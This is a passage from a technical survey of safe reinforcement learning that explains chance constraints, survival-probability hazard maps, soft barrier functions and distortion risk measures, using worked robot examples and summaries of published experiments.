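Methods that differentiate an episode's cost need a soft threshold, but the likelihood-ratio gradient uses only the penalty's value, so an agent can train on the raw violation count. This is still difficult because the agent learns from violations only when they happen, and they are rare under a policy good enough to deploy.

### How many episodes a rare violation takes

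Suppose an agent runs n independent episodes with violation probability q. The observed violation rate has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). For this error to be 10% of q, the agent needs:

n = 100(1 − q)/q

For q = 1%, that is 9,900 episodes, about 99 of which contain a violation. For q = 0.1%, it is 99,900.

Estimating the gradient can take just as many episodes. If the delivery robot takes the shortcut in 20% of episodes, it violates the limit in 1% of them. Each violation contributes 5 to the gradient estimate and every other episode contributes zero, so estimating the true gradient of 0.05 to within 10% again takes 9,900 episodes. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every episode's count is a common way to reduce noise without changing the average gradient. Here, the best constant reduces the number of episodes needed only to 9,500.

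Showing that a probability is below a limit can take far less data than measuring it. If 299 episodes pass without a violation, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 1%.

### Ending the episode at an error state

Ordinary learning methods can handle a violation probability once it takes the form of an expected total cost. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, designate some states as error states, such as a chemical plant with its pressure above a safe threshold. Entering an error state ends the episode and adds a cost of 1, and every other step costs 0. The total is then 1 if the agent reaches an error state and 0 if it doesn't, so:

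P(reaching an error state) = E[ Σₜ eₜ ]

where eₜ is this cost at step t. The sum must be undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, an error 100 steps ahead would count as only 0.37. For a limit on cumulative cost, the agent can track its accumulated cost and treat every total above 25 as an error state.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm learns each action's value V and risk ρ separately and chooses the action with the highest ξV − ρ. The weight ξ starts at zero, which gives the policy with the lowest risk and shows whether any policy can meet the risk limit. The algorithm then raises ξ until the risk exceeds the limit. When V and ρ use the same discount factor, raising ξ is equivalent to gradually lowering a failure penalty of 1/ξ from a very large starting value.

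The algorithm considers only deterministic policies. With a 2% limit on violations, it would return the steady route for the delivery robot, although taking the shortcut 40% of the time earns more and meets the limit.

The main experiment simulated a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best when the tank's outflow is 0.8, but the tank's inflow is random. The tank level starts at 0.4, and over 16 steps the agent chooses among 21 outflows and must keep the level between 0.25 and 0.75. A constant outflow of 0.8 would bring the average level to 0.74 after four steps, and the random inflow would put the actual level above 0.75 about 30% of the time.

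The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow. The analytical method, which Li, Wendt and colleagues published in 2002, assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows.

| Method | Up to 20% violations allowed | Up to 10% allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, responds to tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

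The learned results are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each. With a fixed schedule, learning did better than the analytical method at one limit and worse at the other. The clear improvement came from responding to the tank level. In a harder version that also restricted the concentrations of two substances, the agent's lowest risk was 6.2%.

Geibel and Wysotzki also tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's reweighting of surprises. It learned the constant outflow of 0.8 regardless of the risk setting. The reward under that policy never varies, so a method that measures risk by variation in the reward detects none, even though the tank often overfills.

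### Letting the episode continue

Ending an episode at the first violation also removes all later rewards. This acts as an extra penalty if those rewards would have been positive, but makes the violation more attractive if they would have been negative.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, let the process continue and add a flag to the state. The flag fₜ is 1 while every state so far has been safe, and becomes 0 permanently at the first violation. For a safe starting state:

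P(ever leaving the safe set) = E[ Σₜ (fₜ₋₁ − fₜ) ]

Each term in the sum that measures risk is 1 at the first violation and 0 otherwise. The rewards are discounted but this sum is not, so the best action can depend on time. The state therefore also includes the current discount γᵗ.

With this larger state, Cordiano and colleagues prove that a Lagrange multiplier can recover the optimal value of the constrained problem. They also give conditions for meeting a limit over infinitely many steps. A constant 0.1% risk at every step eventually makes a violation certain, so the chance of a first violation must shrink quickly enough over time. This is possible even with unbounded noise, for example if the system starts close enough to a safe target and its average squared distance from that target shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

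### Planning with a safety budget

A total-cost limit requires the agent to keep track of how much cost it can still afford. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, consider discounted costs, for which the remaining budget can take a vast number of values. They round it to a grid of width w:

starting budget = (d − tail) / w, rounded down

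charge at step t = γᵗ c(s, a) / w, rounded up

The tail is an allowance for all costs after a final step H. Once the budget is negative, the violation probability is 1. If the agent reaches step H with the budget intact, it is 0. For all other cases, the planner works backwards:

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − charge, t + 1)

Here a is the policy's action in state s with budget b at step t. Both roundings make the policy look less safe, so this calculation never misses a violation, but it can reject safe policies. In Lu and Yi's main experiment, the limit is 0.30, the grid width is 0.0015, H is 48 and the tail allowance is 0.005. Rounding can use up as much as 0.005 + 48 × 0.0015 = 0.077 of the limit, so a policy with a steady total cost of 0.23 might fail the test. The table has about 1.7 million entries, covering 176 states, 198 budget levels and 48 steps.

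Choosing the action with the smallest q in every entry minimises the violation probability. This kind of planning can calculate very small probabilities without observing any violations. The true optimum in Marthe and colleagues' inventory problem fails about once in 1.6 million runs, and estimating that rate to within 10% by simulation would take about 160 million runs. However, the calculated probability is only as accurate as the transition probabilities.

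Maximising reward under a limit on the violation probability is harder, because the agent has to divide the permitted risk among situations. Suppose a robot starts each episode in one of three rooms, and each room has its own shortcut. The shortcuts add 6, 5 and 4 to the average reward and 5, 3 and 2 percentage points to the overall violation probability. With a limit of 4%, a deterministic robot can use only one shortcut and add at most 5. A robot that can randomise adds 7.3 by always using the third shortcut and using the second with probability 2/3 when it starts in that room.

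With many rooms, the deterministic version becomes a knapsack problem, where one chooses the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Lu and Yi show that exact planning over deterministic policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Randomised policies avoid this difficulty. The violation probability is an expected sum on the augmented state, so they can be found by linear programming, although the program may be very large.

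### Certifying a policy with estimated probabilities

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lu and Yi sample each state-action pair n times in a simulator. For each pair, they construct a set of transition distributions consistent with the samples. The recursion uses whichever distribution in the set gives the highest violation probability. With high probability, every set contains the true distribution, and the resulting upper bound then holds for every policy. The planner can therefore use the same data to search for the best policy and to certify it.

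Let ε be the permitted loss of reward and ρ a safety margin. The number of samples needed is of the order:

SA × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

The algorithm then comes within ε of the best policy whose rounded violation probability is at least ρ below the limit. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The first term is the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning, so limiting the violation probability doesn't make it harder to learn about rewards. The result assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that a planner can solve the hard optimisation problem.

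Their main experiment used a standard model of a small electricity network. The agent controlled a battery and had to keep the chance of excessive power-line overload below 15%. It chose among 145 policies, and the researchers ran 60 trials at each sample size. The algorithm could not certify any policy with 1,000 or fewer samples per state-action pair. It returned a cautious policy in 59 of the 60 trials with 1,500 samples per pair, and found the best policy every time with 5,000 (4.4 million samples in total).

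The baseline used Markov's inequality, which guarantees the same 15% limit if the average cost is at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. It returned no policy with 10,000 samples per pair. With perfect knowledge it could earn at most 4.455, 0.2% less than the best policy's 4.464. The difference was larger in an artificial problem with eight successive choices between a safe and a risky action, where the direct method earned 4.400 and the baseline 3.908.

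### Training on the raw violation count

Lu and Yi's second algorithm learns from complete episodes without estimating transition probabilities. The policy observes the state, the step number and the remaining budget b. The algorithm counts a violation if the budget is negative by step H, and estimates the gradient of the violation probability q with the likelihood-ratio method. It minimises:

−(1 − γ) E[discounted reward] + (K/2)(q − δ + 2ρ + z)², with z ≥ 0

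δ is the permitted violation probability and K sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm adjusts z along with the policy, so the penalty can disappear whenever q is at most δ − 2ρ. The gradient of the penalty multiplies the estimated excess by the estimated ∇q. The algorithm uses separate episodes for the two estimates, because shared sampling errors would bias their product. It also runs a large batch of episodes periodically and uses smaller batches in between to estimate how the gradient has changed.

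Training does not guarantee a safe result, so the algorithm tests the final candidate on new episodes. For one constraint, the number of test episodes is:

2 log(2/ζ) / ρ²

The algorithm accepts the policy if the observed violation rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ, and otherwise returns "unresolved". The probability of accepting an unsafe policy is at most ζ. A designer who keeps testing new candidates until one passes must divide ζ among the tests.

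Lu and Yi ran this algorithm on the problem with eight choices, with a limit of 13% and ρ = 0.0035. Training took 168 million episodes and the test took 602,267. The observed violation rate was 12.62%, or 12.79% with the margin added, so the policy passed. Its exact violation probability was 12.60%. Training raised the return from 4.167 to 4.295, but the best deterministic policy has a return of 4.404 and the best randomised policy they found has a return of 4.510. The last policy in training had a return of 4.362, but the theory covers a policy drawn at random from the whole run, so they tested one of those. They report only one training run.

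This experiment shows that smoothing isn't necessary, but that using the raw count can require a lot of data, even with only eight choices. The acceptance test is especially inefficient for low limits. For a limit of 0.1% and ζ = 0.05, it needs at least 1.8 million episodes even if none contains a violation. An exact binomial test would need only about 3,000 violation-free episodes for 95% confidence.

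### An update that respects the limit

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want an agent to stay within its limit during training as well as afterwards. They require the probability of leaving a safe set at any step to be at most δ. Let g be the violation probability minus δ, and let r be the direction of parameter change that increases reward fastest. Each update moves in the direction u that is closest to r and satisfies:

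αg + ∇g · u + (m/2)‖u‖² ≤ 0

where α and m are positive constants. Far below the limit, g is very negative and the condition permits large steps in most directions. At the limit, it permits only directions that reduce the violation probability, or no movement.

Suppose the delivery robot adjusts θ, its probability of taking the shortcut, with δ = 0.02 and α = m = 1. The shortcut earns 1 more reward, so r = 1. At θ = 0.2, the condition allows u between −0.2 and 0.1, and the update uses 0.1, the value closest to r. At θ = 0.4, the violation probability is 2% and the closest allowed value is zero. At θ = 0.42, u must be negative, and the closest allowed value is −0.028. At θ = 0.6, no value satisfies the condition, so the update is −∇g/m = −0.05, which doesn't depend on reward. With small steps, the robot settles at θ = 0.4, the best acceptable mixture. No fixed failure penalty makes this mixture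 the only optimum.

With exact gradients and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it. With estimates, Mestres and colleagues prove that any excess over the limit stays below a bound that depends on bias and sampling error. By their formula, keeping the sampling error in the violation probability within 0.01 over 1,000 updates, with 95% confidence, takes about 226,000 episodes per update. For a large neural network, estimating the gradient to a similar accuracy takes even more.

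The theory allows training on the raw violation count, but Mestres and colleagues found that this tended to stall learning, possibly because violations provide little feedback. Short training batches may also have contributed. A humanoid episode lasts 500 steps, but in two of the three humanoid tasks each update uses only 24 steps from each simulated robot, so most updates happen before the episode's outcome is known.

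### Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps

In their robot tests, Mestres and colleagues instead limited the expected number of unsafe steps, which gives the agent feedback at every step. Let M be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. If M is zero, the violation count is also zero. Otherwise the violation count is 1 and M is at least 1. The violation count therefore never exceeds M, and averaging over episodes gives:

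P(M ≥ 1) ≤ E[M]

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ, even if the steps are not independent.

The bound can be very conservative, because:

E[M] = P(M ≥ 1) × E[M | M ≥ 1]

The expected number of unsafe steps overstates the violation probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a violating episode. If a policy is unsafe for 20 steps in 5% of episodes, the expected count is 1, so the upper bound on the violation probability is also 1. To bring the count down to 0.05, the agent must reduce violations to 0.25% of episodes or make each violation much shorter. Counting only the first unsafe step in each episode, as Cordiano and colleagues do, removes the overestimate.

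Discounting creates the opposite problem, because late violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues show that the guaranteed limit rises from δ to δ times the average of γ⁻ᵗ over the episode. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, this average is about 30, so a 10% limit becomes 299%, which guarantees nothing. Their software averages costs over short segments from different parts of an episode, which probably gives late violations more weight, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

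### Humanoid and drone tests

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The cost included a small term that encouraged the robots to stay away from the boundary of the safe set.

| Task | Main safety requirement | δ | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, balanced over the feet | 0.10 | 520 million |
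| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 0.10 | 590 million |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.10 | 790 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 0.05 | 790 million |

Over five random seeds per task, the method produced fewer violations than ordinary PPO, with similar rewards in walking and drone flight. For squatting, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, at about the same reward. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did equally well with the right penalty, so the method's main advantage was that it didn't require choosing one. In drone flight, PPO already included safety penalties, and increasing them made training unstable.

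The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided moving obstacles while staying inside the arena. The paper plots violation rates in simulation but gives neither their final values nor the number of hardware trials. Confirming the drone's 5% limit with 95% confidence would take at least 59 independent flights, all without a violation.

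## Treating cost as a hazard: survival probability and soft barriers

A chance constraint needs a sharp limit. If the limit is 25, the constraint treats a cumulative cost of 24 as harmless and a cost of 26 as a violation. Some dangers have no such limit. For example, a robot working near a radiation source runs about the same risk of losing its electronics in each minute of exposure. For costs of this kind, an agent can minimise the probability of failure directly.

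### The hazard map

Suppose that the agent survives a step of cost c with probability exp(−λc). Here λ is the hazard carried by each unit of cost, not a Lagrange multiplier. If failures at different steps are independent given the costs, the probability of surviving the whole episode is a product:

exp(−λc₀) × exp(−λc₁) × … = exp(−λC)

Averaging over episodes gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = E[1 − exp(−λC)]

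The shaping function 1 − exp(−λc) is the hazard map. With λ = 0.02, one unit of cost causes failure about 2% of the time, and a total cost of 25 causes failure 39% of the time. The same formula gives the probability that C exceeds a random limit drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, which is 50 here.

Survival probabilities multiply from step to step, so the agent can plan with the Howard–Matheson recursion by setting β = −λ and maximising instead of minimising. The agent again needs no record of past costs. Every value now lies between 0 and 1, so none can overflow.

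The bounded range also makes the failure probability easy to estimate. For the rare-disaster policy at λ = 0.02, averaging 1 − exp(−λC) gives a standard error of 10% after about 63 episodes, while simulating failures at random and counting them would take about 350. Estimating the policy's violation probability to the same precision takes 1,900. But the failure probability is easy to estimate partly because the penalty gives disasters so little weight. A disaster costs 21 times as much as an ordinary episode, but its penalty is only 5.4 times as large.

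### A preference for spread

The hazard map is concave, and it is the exponential objective with the sign of β reversed. It therefore ranks the three example policies in the opposite order to every convex penalty.

| Policy | Failure probability, λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | Certainty equivalent, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.039 | 0.330 | 0.865 | 20 |
| Rare-disaster | 0.036 | 0.221 | 0.651 | 12.5 |
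| Borderline | 0.039 | 0.325 | 0.840 | 19.6 |

The rare-disaster policy scores better at every λ. The survival-function identity now weights the chance of exceeding a cost c by λ exp(−λc), which shrinks as c grows. At λ = 0.02, reducing the cost of an ordinary episode from 10 to 9 lowers this policy's failure probability by 0.016. Reducing the cost of a disaster from 210 to 110 lowers it by only 0.005, although this reduces average cost by five times as much.

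The preference also affects single decisions. In the earlier coin-toss example, a robot chose between a certain cost of 10 and a toss that costs 0 or 22. With the hazard map at λ = 0.02, the robot always chooses the toss, even though it costs more on average, because the survival probability is 0.822 with the toss and 0.819 with the certain cost.

This behaviour is correct when cost is a rate of failure. In 1,000 episodes, the steady route would destroy about 330 robots and the shortcut about 221. A robot that incurs a cost of 210 is almost certainly lost, but it can be lost only once, so further cost does no further damage. The model applies only if each unit of cost is equally dangerous whatever came before, so it would not suit metal fatigue, where the same load becomes more dangerous as wear builds up.

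The preference is dangerous when cost measures harm. If C counts injuries, both routes cause 20,000 injuries in 1,000 episodes, but the hazard map gives the shortcut a failure probability a third lower. Raising the cost of each disaster from 210 to a million would increase the average cost to about 50,000, but would raise the failure probability only from 0.2215 to 0.2222. More generally, for a fixed λ, the survival probability can stay the same while the expected cost grows without limit, as Milosevic, Franz and colleagues state in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

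A low score does still limit how often violations occur. Since the hazard map h is increasing, Markov's inequality gives:

P(C > d) ≤ E[h(C)] / h(d)

At λ = 0.02 and d = 25, the bounds are 0.84 for the steady policy, 0.56 for the rare-disaster policy and 0.83 for the borderline policy. The bound for the rare-disaster policy is tighter than the 0.667 from the best convex penalty. To guarantee violations in at most 5% of episodes, a designer would have to keep the failure probability below about 0.02, and even then the violations could be any size.

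### Log-survival as a reward

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, studies agents whose only goal is to stay alive for a given number of steps. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of surviving that step. With a survival probability of exp(−λc), this reward is −λc, so the agent simply minimises its average cost. Jensen's inequality connects the two goals:

log E[exp(−λC)] ≥ −λE[C]

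Any policy with an average cost of at most 25 therefore survives with probability at least 0.607 at λ = 0.02. The bound is exact only if the cost never varies. It is 0.670 for all three example policies, but the rare-disaster policy survives with probability 0.779. Yoshida's agent maximises this lower bound, so it may miss the policy most likely to survive. Maximising the bound is an advantage when costs measure harm, because the average does not depend on how widely costs vary.

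Yoshida tested the log-survival reward on a 3 × 3 grid, where the agent had to keep its battery near 60% and avoid eating an object that halved its chance of surviving the next step. The agent learned to do both from this reward alone.

### Ending future reward at random

Legged robots have limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of every joint, and weighting a separate penalty for each is laborious. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replace the penalties with a chance of losing all future reward. The name stands for Constraints as Terminations. Let vᵢ be the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i. The termination probability is:

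δ = max over i of pᵢ × min(vᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

The scale mᵢ is a moving average of the largest violation in each recent batch of training data, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability that limit i can cause. The simulation continues after a violation, but the learning algorithm multiplies the reward by 1 − δ and treats the episode as having ended with probability δ. In the hazard map, a step with termination probability δ has λc = −log(1 − δ). Ten consecutive steps at δ = 0.25 reduce the weight on later rewards to 5.6% of its original value.

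A few limits, such as the one on collisions, had p = 1 throughout. For the others, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore early and had to comply later. Setting p = 1 for every limit, or ending all reward at any violation, produced a reward of zero. As with infinite penalties, the robot never received a useful signal, because an untrained robot always violates at least one limit.

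On flat ground in simulation, CaT earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, averaged over four training runs. A constrained version of PPO earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. The researchers reproduced this second method themselves and had to turn two of its constraints into rewards before it would converge. On a real four-legged robot, CaT policies crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When the commanded speed was also a constraint, success rose to 91% and violations to 1.7%.

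The termination probability is hard to interpret as a risk because the scale mᵢ shrinks as the robot improves, which raises the probability of termination for the same violation. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies CaT to a legged robot with an arm, notes that the method also lacks the usual budget for violations. The designer can measure the violation rate after training but can't specify it beforehand.

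The scale is also sensitive to extremes. If m is 100, a violation of 1 gets 1% of the maximum termination probability. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a robot to climb obstacles using camera images, first takes the square root of each violation, raising this to 10%. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) examines a related problem in spacecraft that must approach, grasp and steady a tumbling object. Each limit has one scale for the whole task, so a violation that matters during a gentle approach may barely raise the termination probability if grasping produces much larger violations.

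Taking the maximum over limits keeps simultaneous violations from adding up, which makes it easy to add new limits. It also means a robot gains nothing by reducing any violation except the one that currently determines δ.

### What random termination optimises

CaT assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise termination would spare the agent future losses. Chane-Sane and colleagues consider this assumption harmless because a designer can add a constant to every reward. Adding a constant doesn't change the best policy in ordinary discounted learning without an end state, but it can when termination is random.

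Suppose a robot can earn 1 per step safely, or 3 per step with a 1% chance of termination at each step. With γ = 0.99, the safe option is worth 100 and the risky one 149. Adding 10 to every reward changes these values to 1,100 and 647, so the safe option becomes better. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) remarks that earlier applications of CaT had not studied how termination interacts with the reward.

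Milosevic and colleagues explain the effect. They set the probability of continuing after each step to exp(−λc) and show that the agent maximises the reward it collects while alive, subject to a minimum probability of being alive at a random time T. T is geometric, with each step having probability 1 − γ of being the last. Adding a constant η to every reward adds η times this survival probability to the objective, so η acts as the Lagrange multiplier.

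The random time T gives early failures most of the weight. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always fails at step 500 still has a survival probability of 0.993. A designer who cares about the whole episode should use the undiscounted recursion instead.

In one case, the survival probability does determine the average cost. If the cost accumulated by time T has an exponential distribution, requiring an average of at most d is the same as requiring:

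survival probability ≥ 1 / (1 + λd)

Milosevic and colleagues checked this on Safety Gymnasium by plotting how often an unconstrained agent's accumulated cost exceeded each level. The fit was closest for Ant and HalfCheetah. It failed on CarButton, where one of their two algorithms, run with various fixed values of λ, either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. On PointGoal, neither algorithm met the limit after 1 million steps. After 3 million, one averaged a cost of 23.3, under the limit of 25, but with a standard deviation of 11.4.

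Their main application suits the hazard view better. A simulated human with 90 muscles had to walk within limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. Exceeding a limit suggests that the gait is deteriorating, and the task sets no budget for violations. The reward was 1 minus effort, which already contains a constant, so training needed no multiplier. At its best checkpoint, the walker stayed close to human joint movements for 62.9% of the gait cycle. A specialised method that adjusts the effort penalty during training reached 64.6%, but needed 90 million steps to reach its best result, compared with 21 million. With three training runs per method, the difference in quality is too small to matter.

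### Multiplying yes-or-no checks

The hazard in a product over steps can vary. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and defines a check that is 1 while the total is within the limit and 0 afterwards. The average product of these checks is the probability of staying within the limit. The method trains a "safety critic" to estimate this probability for each action and multiplies the action's reward by the estimate.

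This discounts risky rewards but does not rule them out. In their example, a risky action is worth 200 and violates the limit half the time, while a safe one is worth 20. After multiplying by the safety probability, the risky action is still worth 100. Mhamed and Gu suggest raising that probability to a power k. The safe action then becomes better only at k = 4, and as k approaches infinity, only rewards from actions that are certain to be safe count.

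### Barriers that bound the chance of reaching danger

A barrier function bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe region without needing a cost at all. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, look for a function B of the state that meets four conditions:

- B(s) ≥ 0 in every state
- B(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state
- B(s) ≤ η in every starting state
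- E[B(next state)] ≤ B(s), so that B never rises on average

The probability of entering the unsafe region is then at most η. B never rises on average, so its average value when an episode first enters the region, or ends without entering it, is at most η. That average is also at least the probability of entering, because B is at least 1 when an episode enters the region and at least 0 otherwise.

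Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with a charging dock at position 0, where it stops, and a ledge at position 10. If it moves left or right with equal probability, B(x) = x/10 meets the conditions. From position 2, the bound on the probability of reaching the ledge is 0.2, which is exact. If the robot moves towards the dock 60% of the time, the same B is still valid, but the true probability is only 0.022. The tightest barrier is the true probability of reaching danger from each state, so finding a good barrier is about as hard as calculating that probability.

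B depends on quantities such as position and velocity, not on accumulated cost. Chemingui and colleagues cite the paper for a survival function that maps accumulated cost to a bounded risk of failure, a description that fits the hazard map but not the paper's barrier. If a designer added the accumulated cost y to the state and labeled every total above d unsafe, B would bound the violation probability. The Chernoff bound is a barrier of this kind, with B equal to exp(β(y − d)) times the expected value of exp(β × remaining cost). This B is at least 1 when y exceeds d, and its expected value stays the same from step to step.

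### Learning the barrier, the model and the policy

Checking the fourth condition requires sampling many next states from the same state, and a real environment usually can't be restarted from an arbitrary state. Wang and colleagues therefore train a generative model of the environment. One neural network predicts the next state, and a second sets the size of the random noise around that prediction. Because the model is differentiable, the algorithm can also calculate how a change in the policy would affect the barrier.

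The optimisation has two levels. The lower level searches for the barrier with the smallest η under the current policy and model. The upper level adjusts the policy and the model to maximise:

expected reward − (weight × η²) − model error

The algorithm alternates gradient steps on the model, the barrier B and the policy. B is trained to minimize the sum of its average value in starting states, its average shortfall from 1 in unsafe states and its average change per step. Because these are averages, a fall in B at one state can cancel a rise at another, but the proof requires the no-increase condition to hold at every state. Wang and colleagues report that the learned barriers sometimes rise. Their formal guarantee for the real environment assumes unlimited data and a barrier that meets all four conditions exactly.

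They also calculate a practical lower bound on safety. They widen the unsafe region by the largest observed gap between simulated and real trajectories, then retrain the barrier. The bound is 1 minus the retrained barrier's highest value on sampled trajectories. It is estimated from samples, so it isn't a guarantee either.

The table compares the method to two algorithms that limit average cost, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and FOCOPS. The safe rates are averages over five training runs, with 500 simulated episodes each.

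| System | Soft barrier | PPO with multiplier | FOCOPS | Estimated lower bound for soft barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Cart and pole | 100% | 89.3% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Rocket landing | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 89.9% |
| Drone | 100% | 100% | 91% | 93.2% |

The soft barrier had the highest safe rate on every system, tying for first on two. FOCOPS earned more reward on the cart and the drone, where it was also least safe. Both baselines used a cost that was negative in safe states, so time spent far from danger could offset time spent in it. A baseline that limited the violation probability would have been a stronger test.

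The tests also covered few starting points. The rocket and the drone always started within 0.1 units of a single position. A policy with no failures in 500 episodes could still have a failure rate of up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

Training took about eight hours for the cart and a day for the rocket or the drone, each of which has 13 state variables. The model assumes smooth motion, which rules out collisions and footfalls, so the method can't handle the legged robots used to test CaT or the standard Safety Gym tasks. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, identify high-dimensional and partially observed systems as the main obstacle for barrier methods in general.

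## Reweighting the survival function: distortion risk measures

The hazard map changes how much each cost counts and leaves the probabilities alone. A distortion risk measure does the reverse. It keeps every cost at face value and changes the probability of exceeding it:

ρ_g(C) = ∫₀^∞ g(S(c)) dc

The distortion function g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. If g(u) is well above u when u is small, rare high costs get more weight than their true probability. With g(u) = √u, the rare-disaster policy's 5% chance of disaster gets a weight of √0.05 ≈ 22.4%, so the policy scores 10 + 200 × √0.05 ≈ 54.7.

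| Policy | Average, g(u) = u | Square root, g(u) = √u | CVaR, worst 10% | Value at risk, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rare-disaster | 20 | 54.7 | 110 | 10 |
| Borderline | 20 | 22.5 | 26 | 26 |

CVaR over the worst fraction α of episodes is the distortion risk measure with g(u) = min(u/α, 1). This formula also works when a single cost value has positive probability. For value at risk, g jumps from 0 to 1 at α. Value at risk is the lowest cost that an episode exceeds with probability at most α, so keeping it at or below 25 is the same as the chance constraint P(C > 25) ≤ α. Like that constraint, value at risk does not account for how bad a disaster is, and in the table it gives the rare-disaster policy the best rank.

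The shaped average E[h(C)] is linear in the survival function, but a distortion risk measure generally isn't. Suppose the delivery robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the steady route and the shortcut. Under any E[h(C)], the penalty of this mixture is the average of the two routes' penalties. With g(u) = √u, the mixture scores 47.3, while the average of the two routes' scores is 37.4. A concave g never scores a mixture below this average, so a robot that minimises only this score gains nothing by randomising between routes.

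### Coherence and units

Every distortion risk measure rises by k when every cost rises by k, doubles when every cost doubles, and never falls when costs go up. To be coherent, a measure must also never assign the sum of two costs a higher risk than the total of their separate risks. A concave g guarantees this, but value at risk can violate it. Suppose two independent machines each have a 4% chance of causing a cost of 100. At the 5% level, each has a value at risk of 0, but together they have a value at risk of 100, because the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%. With g(u) = √u, each machine has a risk of 20 and the pair has a risk of 32, which is below the total of 40.

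Any concave g gives a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The √u measure, for example, puts half its weight on the plain average and spreads the other half over CVaRs, with more weight on smaller tail fractions. All concave distortions therefore rank the rare-disaster policy last among the three, just as convex penalties do.

The scores are in units of cost and can't be read as violation probabilities. The borderline policy scores 22.5, below the limit of 25, and still exceeds the limit in half its episodes. A score does imply a bound, because S(c) is at least S(d) for every c below d, so ρ_g(C) ≥ d × g(S(d)). For √u this gives:

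P(C > d) ≤ (ρ_g(C) / d)²

The bound is 0.81 for the borderline policy. A designer would have to keep the score below 5.6 to guarantee that violations occur in at most 5% of episodes.

### The policy gradient

Vijayan and Prashanth (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, derived a gradient formula for smooth distortions. They maximise reward, but for costs the formula has the same form:

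∇ρ_g = ∫₀^∞ g′(S(c)) ∇S(c) dc

∇S(c) = E[ 1{C > c} × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The indicator 1{C > c} is 1 if the episode costs more than c and 0 otherwise, so the second line is the likelihood-ratio gradient of the chance of exceeding c. Combining the two lines shows that the distorted objective has the same gradient as a shaped average E[h(C)] with slope h′(c) = g′(S(c)). The shaping function h depends on the current policy, so it changes during training, but it is always convex if g is concave.

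For a robot that takes the shortcut half the time, √u gives a penalty of 5 for an ordinary shortcut episode, 12 for a steady episode and 613 for a disaster. If the robot takes the shortcut less often, disasters become rarer and the penalty for each one grows.

To estimate the gradient, the agent runs m episodes and sorts their costs, C₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ C₍ₘ₎. A fraction 1 − i/m of the episodes rank above C₍ᵢ₎. With C₍₀₎ = 0, the episode with the j-th lowest cost gets the penalty:

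Σ (C₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − C₍ᵢ₎) × g′(1 − i/m), summed over i from 0 to j − 1

The agent then applies the likelihood-ratio method to these penalties. (The published version counts the episodes at or below each level instead, which adds a noisy term for outcomes beyond the highest one sampled.)

The gradient estimate is biased because it applies the curved function g′ to the observed fraction. The risk estimate has a similar bias. As with entropic risk, small batches often contain no disaster, so with 16 episodes the rare-disaster policy's √u score averages 42.7 instead of 54.7. Vijayan and Prashanth prove that the mean squared error of the gradient estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. With N updates of √N episodes each, the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen update is then of order 1/√N.

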